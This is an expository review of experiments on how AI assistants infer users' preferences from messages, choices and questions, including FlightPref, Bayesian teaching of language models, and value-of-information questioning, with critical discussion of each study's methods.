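Sumers and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the score from the episode number, the program, whether the teacher was live, and whether the effect of a live teacher changed over the episodes. They found no main effect of live teaching (p = 0.94), but live learners improved faster from one episode to the next (p = 0.02), which is the result that matters. The lack of a main effect is consistent with the average gaps of 4 to 10 points in the table, because the main effect in a regression of this form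 is the gap when the episode number is zero. If the researchers counted from the start of the game, that is the gap before any teaching, which should be zero.

However, this result is weaker evidence for the value of interaction than it first appears, because the live teachers came from a different website. If they were clearer teachers, there would also be no gap at the start and a widening one later. Separating the two explanations would require drawing all participants from the same pool, recording live sessions with one program, and replaying them to another.

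Even so, replaying changed the comparison between programs. The neural network was 5.3 points behind the literal program on recordings and 0.3 points ahead with live teachers. Sumers and colleagues' overall estimate of the difference between these two has a margin of about 8 points either way, so their order is uncertain. The pragmatic program's advantage over the literal program is clearer, at about 8 points under both conditions, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 12.9.

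The programs scored higher in a second kind of replay, in which the researchers drew each message at random from the whole collection, so that a program learned from many teachers instead of one. The literal program's score rose to 40.5 and the pragmatic program's to 52.5, though the test layouts also differed. The neural network gained the most, which Sumers and colleagues take as a sign that it is vulnerable to the habits of individual teachers. An assistant usually has one user with one set of habits, so a score from pooled feedback probably overstates how well it would learn from that user.

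### The human learners could see their score

The pragmatic program's 42.8 is close to the human learners' 44.3, and Sumers and colleagues describe it as near-human. But the human learners had evidence that the programs lacked, because both players saw the learner's score after each episode. A learner who had just collected four blue circles and lost 20 points could tell what had gone wrong without the teacher's explanation. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the scores gave learners this extra information, which they accepted to keep people engaged.

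*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) gives some idea of how much the score helps. In this earlier game, people collected shapes under nearly the same rules, but some players had no teacher and learned from the score alone. They averaged 59 points over ten rounds. Learners whose teacher typed messages averaged 100, and players who could see the value of every object averaged 168. The score evidently helped a good deal, although the two games coded their objects differently, and a taught learner already knows much of what the score would reveal.

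Human learners were also at a disadvantage because they had to steer with the arrow keys against the clock, while the programs selected the combination of shapes they predicted would be best. In the earlier game, even players who saw all the values got only about 90% of the possible 186 points. Because one bias helped the humans and another hurt them, the near-tie doesn't show whether the program understood the messages as well as a person would. The program also used word lists that the researchers had written for this game and settings they had tuned on the task. The live test does show that all three programs learned something about the reward functions of people who typed freely, with no instruction in how to address a machine.

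*Show or Tell?* also shows how much teaching through language depends on the teacher seeing what the learner sees. Some of its teachers saw the value of each object but not its colour or shape. They could only type messages like "top left corner is the best", and their learners averaged 59, no better than players with no teacher. Teachers who demonstrated by playing the round themselves did about equally well with either view, at 98 and 105. In the 2021 game, every teacher could see the learner's colours and shapes, which favours language.

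### The rules of FlightPref

FlightPref is closer to what an assistant does. One player, the customer, sees a reward function that the other player, the assistant, does not see. In the first round, both see three flights, and the customer types a message describing the best one. In each later round, with three new flights, the assistant can either book one immediately or ask the customer for another message. If the assistant books the wrong flight, the customer has to describe the right one.

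A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for help lost 20. If the penalty for asking is a flat 20 points, an assistant should book without help only when it is at least 64% sure. Pairs played six games of six rounds for $4, plus 20 cents for every 25 points, so a pair that got all 36 bookings right without help could earn more from the bonus than from the basic pay. To screen players, Lin and colleagues required candidates to have completed at least 5,000 tasks and to play the game for 15 minutes while showing active participation.

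Each flight has eight features. Four indicate whether the airline is American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest, and the others are the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, and how long before the customer's meeting the flight arrives. Lin and colleagues drew a weight for each feature at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Two customers in five therefore preferred higher prices, and customers cared about more than six of the eight features on average.

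The dataset contains 2,568 messages from 813 games, or about three per game. Some messages only identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64", "jetblue one"). Others rule out options ("anything but american"). A few customers tried to state all their preferences at once in messages of several sentences, and one explained that "paying more is important". Many messages fall between identifying a flight and stating a preference.

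### What the words added to the choice

Lin and colleagues set aside 91 games for evaluation and replayed them to three versions of their model. The action-only version learns from the flight that the message identifies, the description-only version learns from the words, and the full model uses both. To help readers interpret the percentages, the table also includes learners given the exact values of some weights and no information about the others.

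| Learner | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Knows one weight | 43.0% |
| Knows two weights | 51.5% |
| Action only | 52.8% |
| Description only | 57.8% |
| Full model | 59.1% |
| Knows three weights | 60.2% |
| Always uses the better of action only and description only | 62.9% |
| Knows four weights | 64.7% |

After a few short messages, the full model predicted new choices nearly as well as a learner with the exact values of three of the eight weights. It beat the description-only model by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about one point on each figure. The difference is still statistically significant because all the models were tested on the same rounds, which removes most of the noise from differences in game difficulty.

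How the model interpreted the words affected its score more than adding the flight did. Two versions that used a network to predict weights directly from a message scored 53.6% and 52.7%. Using a speaker model instead raised the score by five or six percentage points.

The switching learner in the table uses whichever version turned out to be more accurate for each round, so it requires hindsight. But its 62.9% accuracy shows that some messages convey more through the flight they pick out and others through the preferences they describe. After "the cheaper the better", action only was 37 percentage points more accurate than description only. That message describes a preference about only one of the eight features, while the flight it picks out is evidence about all of them. After a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!", description only was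 52 points more accurate.

The relative usefulness of the two sources also changed during a game. The words were the better evidence after one or two messages, but customers kept mentioning the same prominent features, so later messages added less than the new flights did. As messages accumulated, the full model's lead over the action-only model therefore shrank, while its lead over the description-only model grew and became statistically significant at five or more messages. Lin and colleagues merged the rounds with five and six messages because there were fewer than 25 of each, so this last result is based on little data.

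One reason to be cautious about the action-only score of 52.8% is that nobody clicked on a flight, so the program had to infer each choice from a message. The network it used for this picked the right flight only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues left out the rounds it got wrong, the full model's lead over the description-only model after six messages rose from about 2 points to 6. A booking site that records clicks would get better evidence from choices than FlightPref suggests, and words would have a smaller advantage over choices, or perhaps none.

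### Random weights and paid teachers

Random weights let Lin and colleagues score a learner exactly, but they also remove everything an assistant could know in advance. The models in FlightPref start by treating every set of weights as equally likely, which matches how Lin and colleagues drew the weights. That assumption would be wrong for real travellers, most of whom would rather pay less, and starting from that knowledge should help a learner. But real travellers also care about things that are not among the eight features. The 59.1% figure may therefore overstate or understate how well this method would serve real users. The comparison between models is safer, since all three versions faced the same customers with the same starting beliefs. The finding that words give information beyond the choice they identify does not depend on the customer having ordinary tastes.

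What customers mention probably depends on how unusual their assigned preferences are. A customer assigned a preference for expensive flights has to say so, or the assistant may assume the opposite. A traveller who wants a cheap flight can leave that unsaid, and a learner trained on FlightPref might mistake the silence for indifference.

In both games, players earned more when the learner did well, and FlightPref's instructions told customers to hope that their assistant would "figure out what you like" over time. The results still show that people can convey several reward weights in a few lines of typing when they try, but people who aren't paid to teach may describe their preferences in a smaller share of messages. In their 2022 mushroom experiment, Sumers and colleagues varied how long a listener would act alone, and people preferred to give instructions when the listener would choose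 only once. Someone who wants to get today's flight booked is in a similar situation. In ordinary use, then, a learner that relies only on descriptions would have less to work with, and the flights themselves would matter more than they did in FlightPref.

The choice of evaluation games shifts the results in the same direction. The 91 games were the highest-scoring ones, about a ninth of the total, selected because their players communicated most effectively. Players lost points for every request for help, so these games also have relatively few messages, and description only beats action only when there are few messages. Part of its 5-point lead may come from this selection. The full model beat action only at every number of messages, so a different mix of long and short games would not reverse that result. Whether it would hold for customers who communicate less clearly is unknown. Sumers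 and colleagues kept all their pairs, including learners who ignored their teachers and teachers who misunderstood the game, which makes their absolute scores more believable.

Another weakness is that Lin and colleagues split the data by game. Each pair played six games, so some customers in the evaluation data probably also appear in the training data, and the networks may have learned how those people write.

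All the FlightPref scores also come from replays. The recorded customers spoke when a human assistant was unsure or had just made a mistake, which is not necessarily when a model would have needed help. In the shapes game, moving from recordings to live teachers shifted the gap between two programs by more than 5 points. The scales differ, but a lead of 1.3 points on recordings is weak evidence of which FlightPref model would do better with a live customer. There is also no comparable human score, because the human assistants only chose from the next set of three flights, whereas the models faced 1,000 sets after each message.

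An experiment with people's own preferences found the opposite ranking of words and choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. A language model given the 13 choices predicted 74% of their later choices, and one given the instructions predicted 71%. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Unlike in FlightPref, the participants had to work out their own preferences and wrote only one message, and the model was given their choices rather than having to infer them. The result is still a good reason not to assume that words beat choices when the experimenter hasn't told people what they want.

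### Later experiments with assigned preferences

Later researchers kept the assigned reward but changed other parts of the design. In one task from *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023), a customer and a travel agent plan a day in a city. The customer has ten random preferences but sees each one only as a strong or mild like or dislike, not as an artificially precise weight, because people cannot put numbers on what they want. When the agent proposes an itinerary, the customer sees its score, which imitates how people know how they feel about a concrete plan even if they could not have named their preferences beforehand. Across this and two other tasks, the dialogues between people averaged 13 messages, about four times as many as in a FlightPref game, which makes them better for studying how preferences emerge over many turns.

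*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* reused FlightPref's messages to learn more from each comparison. The researchers took 20 of the reward functions with their customers' descriptions and had GPT-4 mark which of the eight features each description mentioned. If a customer preferred flight A to flight B and mentioned only the airline, the program swapped the two flights' prices, kept the customer's answer, and added the result as a new comparison. Combined with questions about individual features, this produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the usual method needed. Its success on FlightPref is a little surprising, because most of the unmentioned features do matter to the customer. The swaps use only values from the two flights being compared, which limits the error they introduce.

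The same researchers then tested the approach on 36 people, 12 for each way of asking. People who described the important features in addition to answering the other questions reported no more frustration than people who only picked the better mushroom, but groups of 12 can rule out only large differences. The participants also learned to read a reward function and calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the experiment tested whether people can describe a calculation in words, which is quite different from describing their own tastes.

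The 2022 mushroom experiment also tested whether an imperfect inference from language still helps a program that can learn from experience. Sumers and colleagues gave simulated learners one message from a participant, then let them make 25 choices and observe the reward each time. Learners without a message lost 12.14 points in total compared with always choosing the best mushroom. Learners that took the message literally lost 10.23, and those that reasoned about why the speaker chose it lost 9.55. An assistant that gets complaints and corrections after each booking could likewise use a user's first remarks as a starting point.

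Researchers still use the three-flight format to test language models, for instance in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), but in that paper the learner sees only which flight the user chose and gets no message.

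## Simulated users who reveal preferences by choosing

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the messages out of the flight game and replaced the customer with a program. The assistant, now a language model, recommends one of three flights, and the simulated user replies with a stock sentence such as "Your option Flight 1 is incorrect. I prefer Flight 2." The reply reveals only which flight the user prefers, so the study tests whether a model can update its beliefs about a user over several turns, but not whether it can understand a description of what the user likes.

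Flights have four features instead of FlightPref's eight: departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward weights take the same five values as in FlightPref, which allows 625 combinations. Leaving out the user with no preferences gives 624 simulated users, who always choose the flight with the highest reward. A conversation lasts five rounds, with three new flights each time. After each round, the researchers measured held-out accuracy by having the model pick a flight from each of 100 other sets of three, without feedback. Random guessing again scores 33%.

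### What five choices can reveal

With so few possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The Bayesian assistant that Qiu and colleagues built starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of the users who remain and recommends the flight with the highest reward under that average.

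One of the paper's example conversations begins with these flights:

| Flight | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:00 PM | 2 hr 30 min | 1 | $370 |
| 2 | 10:00 PM | 4 hr 24 min | 0 | $730 |
| 3 | 3:36 PM | 16 hr 6 min | 0 | $900 |

The user prefers Flight 2. Applying the rule by hand leaves roughly 180 of the 624 users. About three-quarters of them like late departures, which is expected because Flight 2 leaves last. But about a third prefer low prices and about half prefer high ones, so we still know little about this user's price preference.

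The Bayesian assistant picks the user's best flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the remaining errors occur because five choices often fit several possible users who would want different flights next time. *Value of Information* (2026) adds clarifying questions to the same task. Qiu and colleagues treat 81% as the upper limit for any assistant. That figure is probably close to the limit, but the flight with the highest expected reward is not always the one most likely to be the user's favourite, so an assistant that chose the most likely favourite might do slightly better.

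### Models that stop learning after one round

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models that had no special training. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current models. In most of the names, the number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
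| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The three smallest models learned almost nothing from four more choices. Llama 3 70B learned more, but after five rounds it did only as well as the Bayesian assistant did after one. The human figures come from 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. These people improved significantly, but the comparison with the models is rough because the researchers scored people's recommendations on the flights in the game rather than on the 100 extra sets.

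Several changes to the test made little difference to Gemma 2 9B's performance. It reached 39% when asked to reason step by step and stayed at 37% when the conversation was extended to 30 rounds. It also did no better when the flights appeared as plain numbers, so trouble reading times and prices does not explain its performance.

This is partly because models default to general assumptions about people. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Consistent with this, Gemma did worse the further a user's weights were from its assumptions before the conversation.

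Gemma also had trouble using preferences once it had them. When the researchers asked it to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and then calculated the best flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. They also gave Gemma the Bayesian assistant's beliefs in words, as percentages for each possible rating of each feature. Gemma then recommended the right flight only 38% of the time, but when the researchers calculated the best flight from the ratings it gave after reading those beliefs, accuracy was 62%. This test is the closest the study comes to testing stated preferences, and it suggests that a model can have useful information about a user and still recommend the wrong flight. However, a list of percentages is harder to use than "I hate changing planes", and the result is for one small model.

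### Why guesses can teach better than answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models, training them further to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. They generated ten conversations for each simulated user, or 6,240 in total. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, the examples used the Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong, particularly in the early rounds. They call the second method Bayesian teaching.

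| Model | Training examples | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
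| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

These figures are accuracy on the user's true choice after five rounds. On flights, the guesses scored 13 to 15 points higher than the correct answers.

This is possible because the roughly 180 users whose preferences fit the choice of Flight 2 will want different flights on the next screen. Training on correct answers pairs the same conversation with Flight 1 for one user and Flight 3 for another, and nothing in the conversation explains the difference. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on the conversation (apart from ties), so training on its recommendations pairs the same conversation with a consistent answer. With unlimited examples, the correct answers should also average out to the right probabilities, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding more conversations.

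They also tested two other explanations for the gain. The first was that any wrong answers would help, by keeping the model from memorising its examples. To test this, they trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40% of them at random with wrong ones, roughly matching the Bayesian assistant's error rate. Gemma then scored only 45%. The second explanation was that the model benefited from the assistant's accurate starting assumption that all users are equally common. Models trained on assistants that started from Gemma's own assumptions, or from the opposite of them, still scored 71% and 66% respectively. The starting assumption therefore matters somewhat, but most of the gain comes from how the recommendations follow the evidence.

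A model can also learn from the teacher's beliefs. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma both to recommend flights and to state the Bayesian assistant's best estimate of the weights, it scored 78%. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a film recommendation task where a simulated user compares ten pairs of films. Llama 3.1 8B found the user's favourite among 40 new films 8.5% of the time when it learned only the teacher's questions and recommendations, and 34.5% of the time when it also learned to write down the estimated weights and each film's score. Without the estimates, the model's questions still gathered much of the necessary information, but it usually couldn't turn the answers into the right recommendation.

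### Hotels and shopping

All 624 reward functions appeared in training, so the flight scores alone don't show that a model can learn about a new kind of user. The hotel task is a better test because it replaces the flight features with distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. Models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses about flights scored 59% to 66% on hotels, compared with 81% for a Bayesian assistant built for hotels. These models also kept most of their advantage when flights had from two to eight features.

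Web shopping is further from the training data. The products are real and have long descriptions, and a simulated user might want an eco-friendly bed that is easy to assemble. The possible preferences are hard to list in full, so there is no exact Bayesian assistant for comparison. Bayesian teaching on flight data still raised accuracy by 11 to 26 points, though models trained on shopping data did better, at 81% to 84%. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of flight training was not significant.

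In all of these tasks, the model recommends one of a few options and then learns which one the user wanted. Li and colleagues found almost no transfer between tasks with different forms. Of three such tasks (film recommendation, circuit decoding and word guessing), models trained on two were no better than untrained models at the third. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to teach models to learn from choices, and there is little reason to expect it to help them learn from complaints or descriptions.

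### People as users

To test the models on real choices, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to play the user. Each person rated their own preferences for the four features from 1 to 5, then chose from three flights in each of five rounds. The models received only the choices. The researchers used the ratings to check how predictable people were, and the ratings predicted only 60% of the choices, although the instructions asked people to choose consistently with them. Inattention probably explains some of the mismatch, but a five-point rating is also a crude measure of a trade-off. Someone who dislikes stops may sensibly accept one to save $500.

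The untuned models did well with these users from the start but did not improve. Most participants preferred cheaper flights, whereas two in five simulated users preferred expensive ones, so the models' assumptions about people in general, which had hurt them in the simulation, helped them here. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose weights matched a participant's, untuned Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%.

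The fine-tuned models improved from round to round. Those trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses stayed ahead of those trained on correct answers, but they beat the untuned models only in some model families. Gemma's gain from Bayesian teaching was larger among the 40% of people whose choices matched their ratings in at least four rounds.

With human users, the models trained by Bayesian teaching even outperformed the Bayesian assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic programs. It may have more to do with this particular program, which permanently rules out the true reward function after a single choice inconsistent with it. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for mistakes, for example with the exp(β · r) formula, would be a stronger competitor.

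### Beliefs inside the models

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without representing anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, examines the internal representations of the fine-tuned models to test whether this happens. Its main measure is agreement, which is how often a model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian assistant. Gemma agreed with the assistant 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after training on correct answers. Agreement is different from accuracy, because the assistant itself misses the user's true choice in 19% of cases.

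Gemma 2 9B processes text in 42 layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes, which are linear formulas, to estimate the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user from these numbers. The probes began to work in layers 15 to 25. They were scored on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and a uniform guess gets between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. They came within 0.25 of a perfect match for the model with Bayesian teaching and within 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers. For the untuned model, they were no better than a uniform guess.

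A probe may read information that the model doesn't use in its answer, so the researchers also edited that information. For instance, to make Gemma represent a user as liking long flights, they averaged its internal numbers over 500 conversations that strongly suggested this preference, then blended the average into its internal numbers for a new conversation. They measured how often Gemma's recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have changed, and how often it stayed the same when the Bayesian assistant's would have. The score is the average of these two rates, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0.5. Gemma with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77, and Gemma trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

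This is decent evidence that Gemma uses its beliefs after Bayesian teaching, but only in part. The edit worked well only when it covered eight layers and 33 positions in the text. It had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though Bayesian teaching had improved Qwen's recommendations too. The researchers also chose the layers and positions that suited Gemma with Bayesian teaching, which may have put the other version of Gemma at a disadvantage.

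Another test supports the idea that training on correct answers leaves some information unused. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the Bayesian assistant's rule to the beliefs their probes read, and calculated the best flight. This raised agreement from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers, but by only 2 percentage points for the model with Bayesian teaching.

The models don't seem to keep a running estimate as the Bayesian assistant does. When the researchers blocked Gemma from using anything before the latest feedback, so that it had to carry an estimate forward from turn to turn, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. A second restriction, which still let Gemma use all the earlier choices at the end, reduced it only to 68%. Gemma apparently relies more on looking back at the conversation than on a running estimate, although both restrictions lowered agreement.

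### Newer models

Recent small models start with the same weakness. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-4B on the flight task with up to 25 interactions per user. The models scored 40% to 42% without training. The researchers then trained each model to match the answers it would have given if it had already seen the user's next reply, which raised accuracy to between 62% and 74%. Having the model also keep a written list of guesses about the user's preferences added at most 3 percentage points.

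When Hwang and colleagues gave those written guesses to the untrained models, however, accuracy rose by 8 to 14 points. Gemma 2 9B had gained almost nothing from the Bayesian assistant's percentages. Newer models may be better at applying preferences stated in words, or short sentences may be easier to use than percentages.

None of these results come from today's strongest models, which reason at length before they answer, and related tasks suggest that this reasoning matters a great deal. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), GPT-5 had to identify the right one of four cues from 15 rounds of evidence, and succeeded 52% of the time without extended reasoning and 80% with it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models come close to exact Bayesian updates with reasoning switched on, and do much worse without it. Among the seven models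 of 3 to 70 billion parameters that Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared in *BayesBench*, the larger ones were better at accumulating evidence over turns. The flat curves are therefore good evidence about small models that answer immediately, but a poor guide to what a current assistant could do.

Even so, a language model may not be the best tool for updating an estimate of what a user wants. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model only to make the initial estimate for a new user, then updates that estimate with an ordinary Bayesian calculation. On datasets of choices about transport, cars, beer and banking, this method was never significantly worse than showing the language model a user's earlier choices and asking it to predict the next one, and on some datasets it was up to 17 points more accurate.

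## Simulated users who answer questions in words

The simulated customers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments could only pick a flight. An assistant that can ask questions can learn what the customer wants without waiting for a set of flights that happens to reveal it, but it has to decide what to ask. To test such assistants, researchers usually have a language model play the user. They give the model preferences and instructions for answering, and the instructions determine how truthful and complete its answers are.

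### Questions that narrow down the user

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to be one of four types. One always wants JetBlue, one always wants Delta, one hates stops, and one wants the lowest price. The usual measure of the assistant's uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each type. Four equally likely types give 2 bits, which is the number of perfectly chosen yes/no questions needed to identify the traveller. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer will reduce the entropy:

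gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

| Question | Who says yes | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the airline matter most to you?" | JetBlue fan, Delta fan | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Do you mainly want the lowest price?" | Price-minder | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| The airline question, if 10% of answers are wrong | JetBlue fan, Delta fan (usually) | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

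The airline question always leaves two equally likely types, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The price question identifies the traveller's type a quarter of the time, but otherwise leaves three types, or 1.58 bits. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a yes to the airline question leaves each of the two types who favour the airline at 45% and each of the other two at 5%, so the assistant can't rule out any type.

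The best question therefore depends on how reliably people answer it. Most travellers know whether they want the cheapest flight, but to say whether the airline matters *most*, they have to compare it with everything else. If only the airline answers are unreliable, the price question is better, with 0.81 bits compared with 0.53 for the airline question.

### Questions that would change the recommendation

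Information gain measures everything the assistant learns about the user, whether or not it affects the current choice. Suppose the search returns only a nonstop JetBlue flight for $300 and a one-stop Delta flight for $200. The user who prefers JetBlue and the user who dislikes stops want the JetBlue flight, while the user who prefers Delta and the user who cares about price want the Delta flight. Before asking anything, the assistant has a 50% chance of recommending the right flight.

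The airline question provides a full bit of information but doesn't improve the recommendation, because either answer leaves two users who want different flights. A yes leaves the two who care about the airline, and a no leaves the one who hates stops and the one who cares about price. The price question provides less information but is more useful. If the answer is yes, the Delta flight is certain to be right, and if it is no, the JetBlue flight is right two times out of three. The chance of a correct recommendation rises to ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔, or 75%.

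Decision theory measures this difference with the value of information:

value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward now)

If a correct recommendation is worth 1, the airline question has a value of 0 and the price question has a value of 0.25. A question has a value of 0 if the same recommendation would be best whatever the user answered.

The assistant in *Value of Information* applies this rule using probabilities from a language model. At each turn, the model writes a few closed questions, predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates the user's preferences assuming that answer. The assistant then asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. Otherwise, it stops and makes its recommendation.

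Because value is measured in units of reward, the assistant asks more questions when more reward is at stake. In one pair of examples, each question subtracted 0.05 points, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point, and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. The assistant guessed the animal after about eight questions and diagnosed the patient after 13, both correctly. If it had instead stopped at 90% confidence, it would have asked 17 questions about the animal but only nine about the patient, and its diagnosis would have been wrong.

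In the flight task, the assistant sees five of a simulated traveller's earlier choices and can ask questions before recommending one of three new flights. With GPT-4.1, the assistant earned an average reward of 0.17 when it asked no questions and 0.36 when it always asked four. With the value rule, it also earned 0.36 but asked an average of only 1.5 questions.

These results depend on the model's estimates, which were sometimes poor. When the assistant used the true cost of 0.05 per flight question, it asked 0.8 questions on average and earned 0.25 after costs. The version that assumed a cost of 0.01 would have earned about 0.28 at the true cost, so the first version stopped asking too soon. In the guessing games, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked too many questions. At a cost of 0.20 per question, it finished 0.96 points behind an assistant that never asked any, which should not happen on average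 if the estimates are right.

Looking only one question ahead can also make the assistant stop too soon. The airline question has no value by itself, but asking it and then one more question would settle the booking. The rule also considers only the current booking, although learning that a traveller hates stops is more useful if they will be back next week.

The study compares the value rule with fixed numbers of questions and with confidence thresholds, but not with information gain, so it doesn't show how much the distinction matters in practice. The simulated traveller has a hidden reward function, which is also used to score the recommendation. The published prompts for the flight task cover only the assistant's side, so it is unclear how frank or accurate the traveller's answers were.

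### What an assistant can know before it asks

Knowing which preferences tend to go together makes a new user's preferences easier to guess. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) uses this to personalise explanations. A physical therapist and a patient with no medical training might both ask how to treat lower back pain but need very different answers. Each task has 15 possible preferences, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. A simulated user cares about only two to four of them, and the assistant can ask five questions.

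Their system, CAPE, first uses the complete profiles of other users to fit a regression for each preference that predicts it from the others. It then asks a new user about the preference that is most uncertain, or the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the rest. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or expresses no preference, and CAPE updates its predictions for everything it hasn't asked about. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the explanation. In one example, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user wants that tone.

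The scores below are averages over medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. A response written with no information about the user scores 0%, and one written from the full profile scores 100%.

| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the user is average | 0 | 75.5% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 5 | 68.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

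With five questions, CAPE scored about 5 points higher than a baseline that asks nothing and assumes an average user. This is a fairer comparison than the one Bose and colleagues emphasise, with the trained language model, because that model did worse than the baseline. In one medical problem, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions.

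Choosing the questions carefully contributed little of this. When CAPE asked about preferences at random, it scored within 0.01 of the best strategy on the judge's five-point scale in all four subjects. In a separate analysis, careful selection saved about one question per user. The learned correlations mattered much more, since without them CAPE stayed close to the average-user score even as it asked more questions. Question choice is probably more important when one answer is of little use for predicting the others, as with the independent random weights in FlightPref.

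In these tests, the simulated user's prompt lists its preferences and instructs it to answer in one or two sentences, volunteer nothing, and never invent a preference that isn't on the list. If a question concerns something else, it replies "I don't have a strong preference about that". GPT-4.1 then grades the explanation one preference at a time, given the user's desired level for each. Because CAPE receives ratings, its score is evidence of how well it infers unstated preferences, but not of how well it understands free text, which Bose and colleagues leave to future work.

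### Turning one remark into many comparisons

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) translates a remark into dozens of choices rather than one. The user is tuning something expensive to test, such as the structure of a car, and cares about several measured outcomes, such as weight and crash safety.

The usual tool for such problems is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a model that estimates how good each untested setting would be, along with the uncertainty of the estimate, and then tests settings that look good or are uncertain enough that they might be. This normally requires a number or a comparison from the user after each test. LILO gets its evidence from conversation:

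1. The user states a general goal.
2. The system tests a batch of settings and records the outcomes.
3. A language model reads the outcomes and the conversation so far, and asks the user two questions.
4. The user answers in ordinary sentences.
5. The language model goes through as many as 64 pairs of outcomes and judges which one in each pair the user would prefer.
6. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, converts these judgements into the utility of each setting.
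7. The system uses the estimates to choose the next batch and returns to step 2.

The sixth step allows for mistakes in the fifth by having the Gaussian process treat each judgement as a noisy comparison, much as the Bradley–Terry model would. On three test problems, the language model's judgements matched the user's true preferences 85% of the time in the first round and over 90% later. Asking the language model to compare outcomes also worked better than asking it to score each one directly.

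Across ten problems, one message per round did at least as well as 8 to 16 error-free comparisons per round, particularly in the early rounds. When Kobalczyk and colleagues extended the test from eight rounds to sixteen, methods using comparisons or exact utilities caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. FlightPref showed a similar pattern. A remark such as "latency matters most to me" ranks many pairs of outcomes at once but doesn't specify exact trade-offs.

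The figure of 8 to 16 comparisons also depends on a simulated user that had more information about its own preferences than people usually do. The language model playing the user received a description of its utility function and a table of the exact utility of every outcome, broken down into the contribution of each measurement. The prompt instructed the model to analyse the shape of the function before replying, to avoid vacuous statements, and not to reveal the formula.

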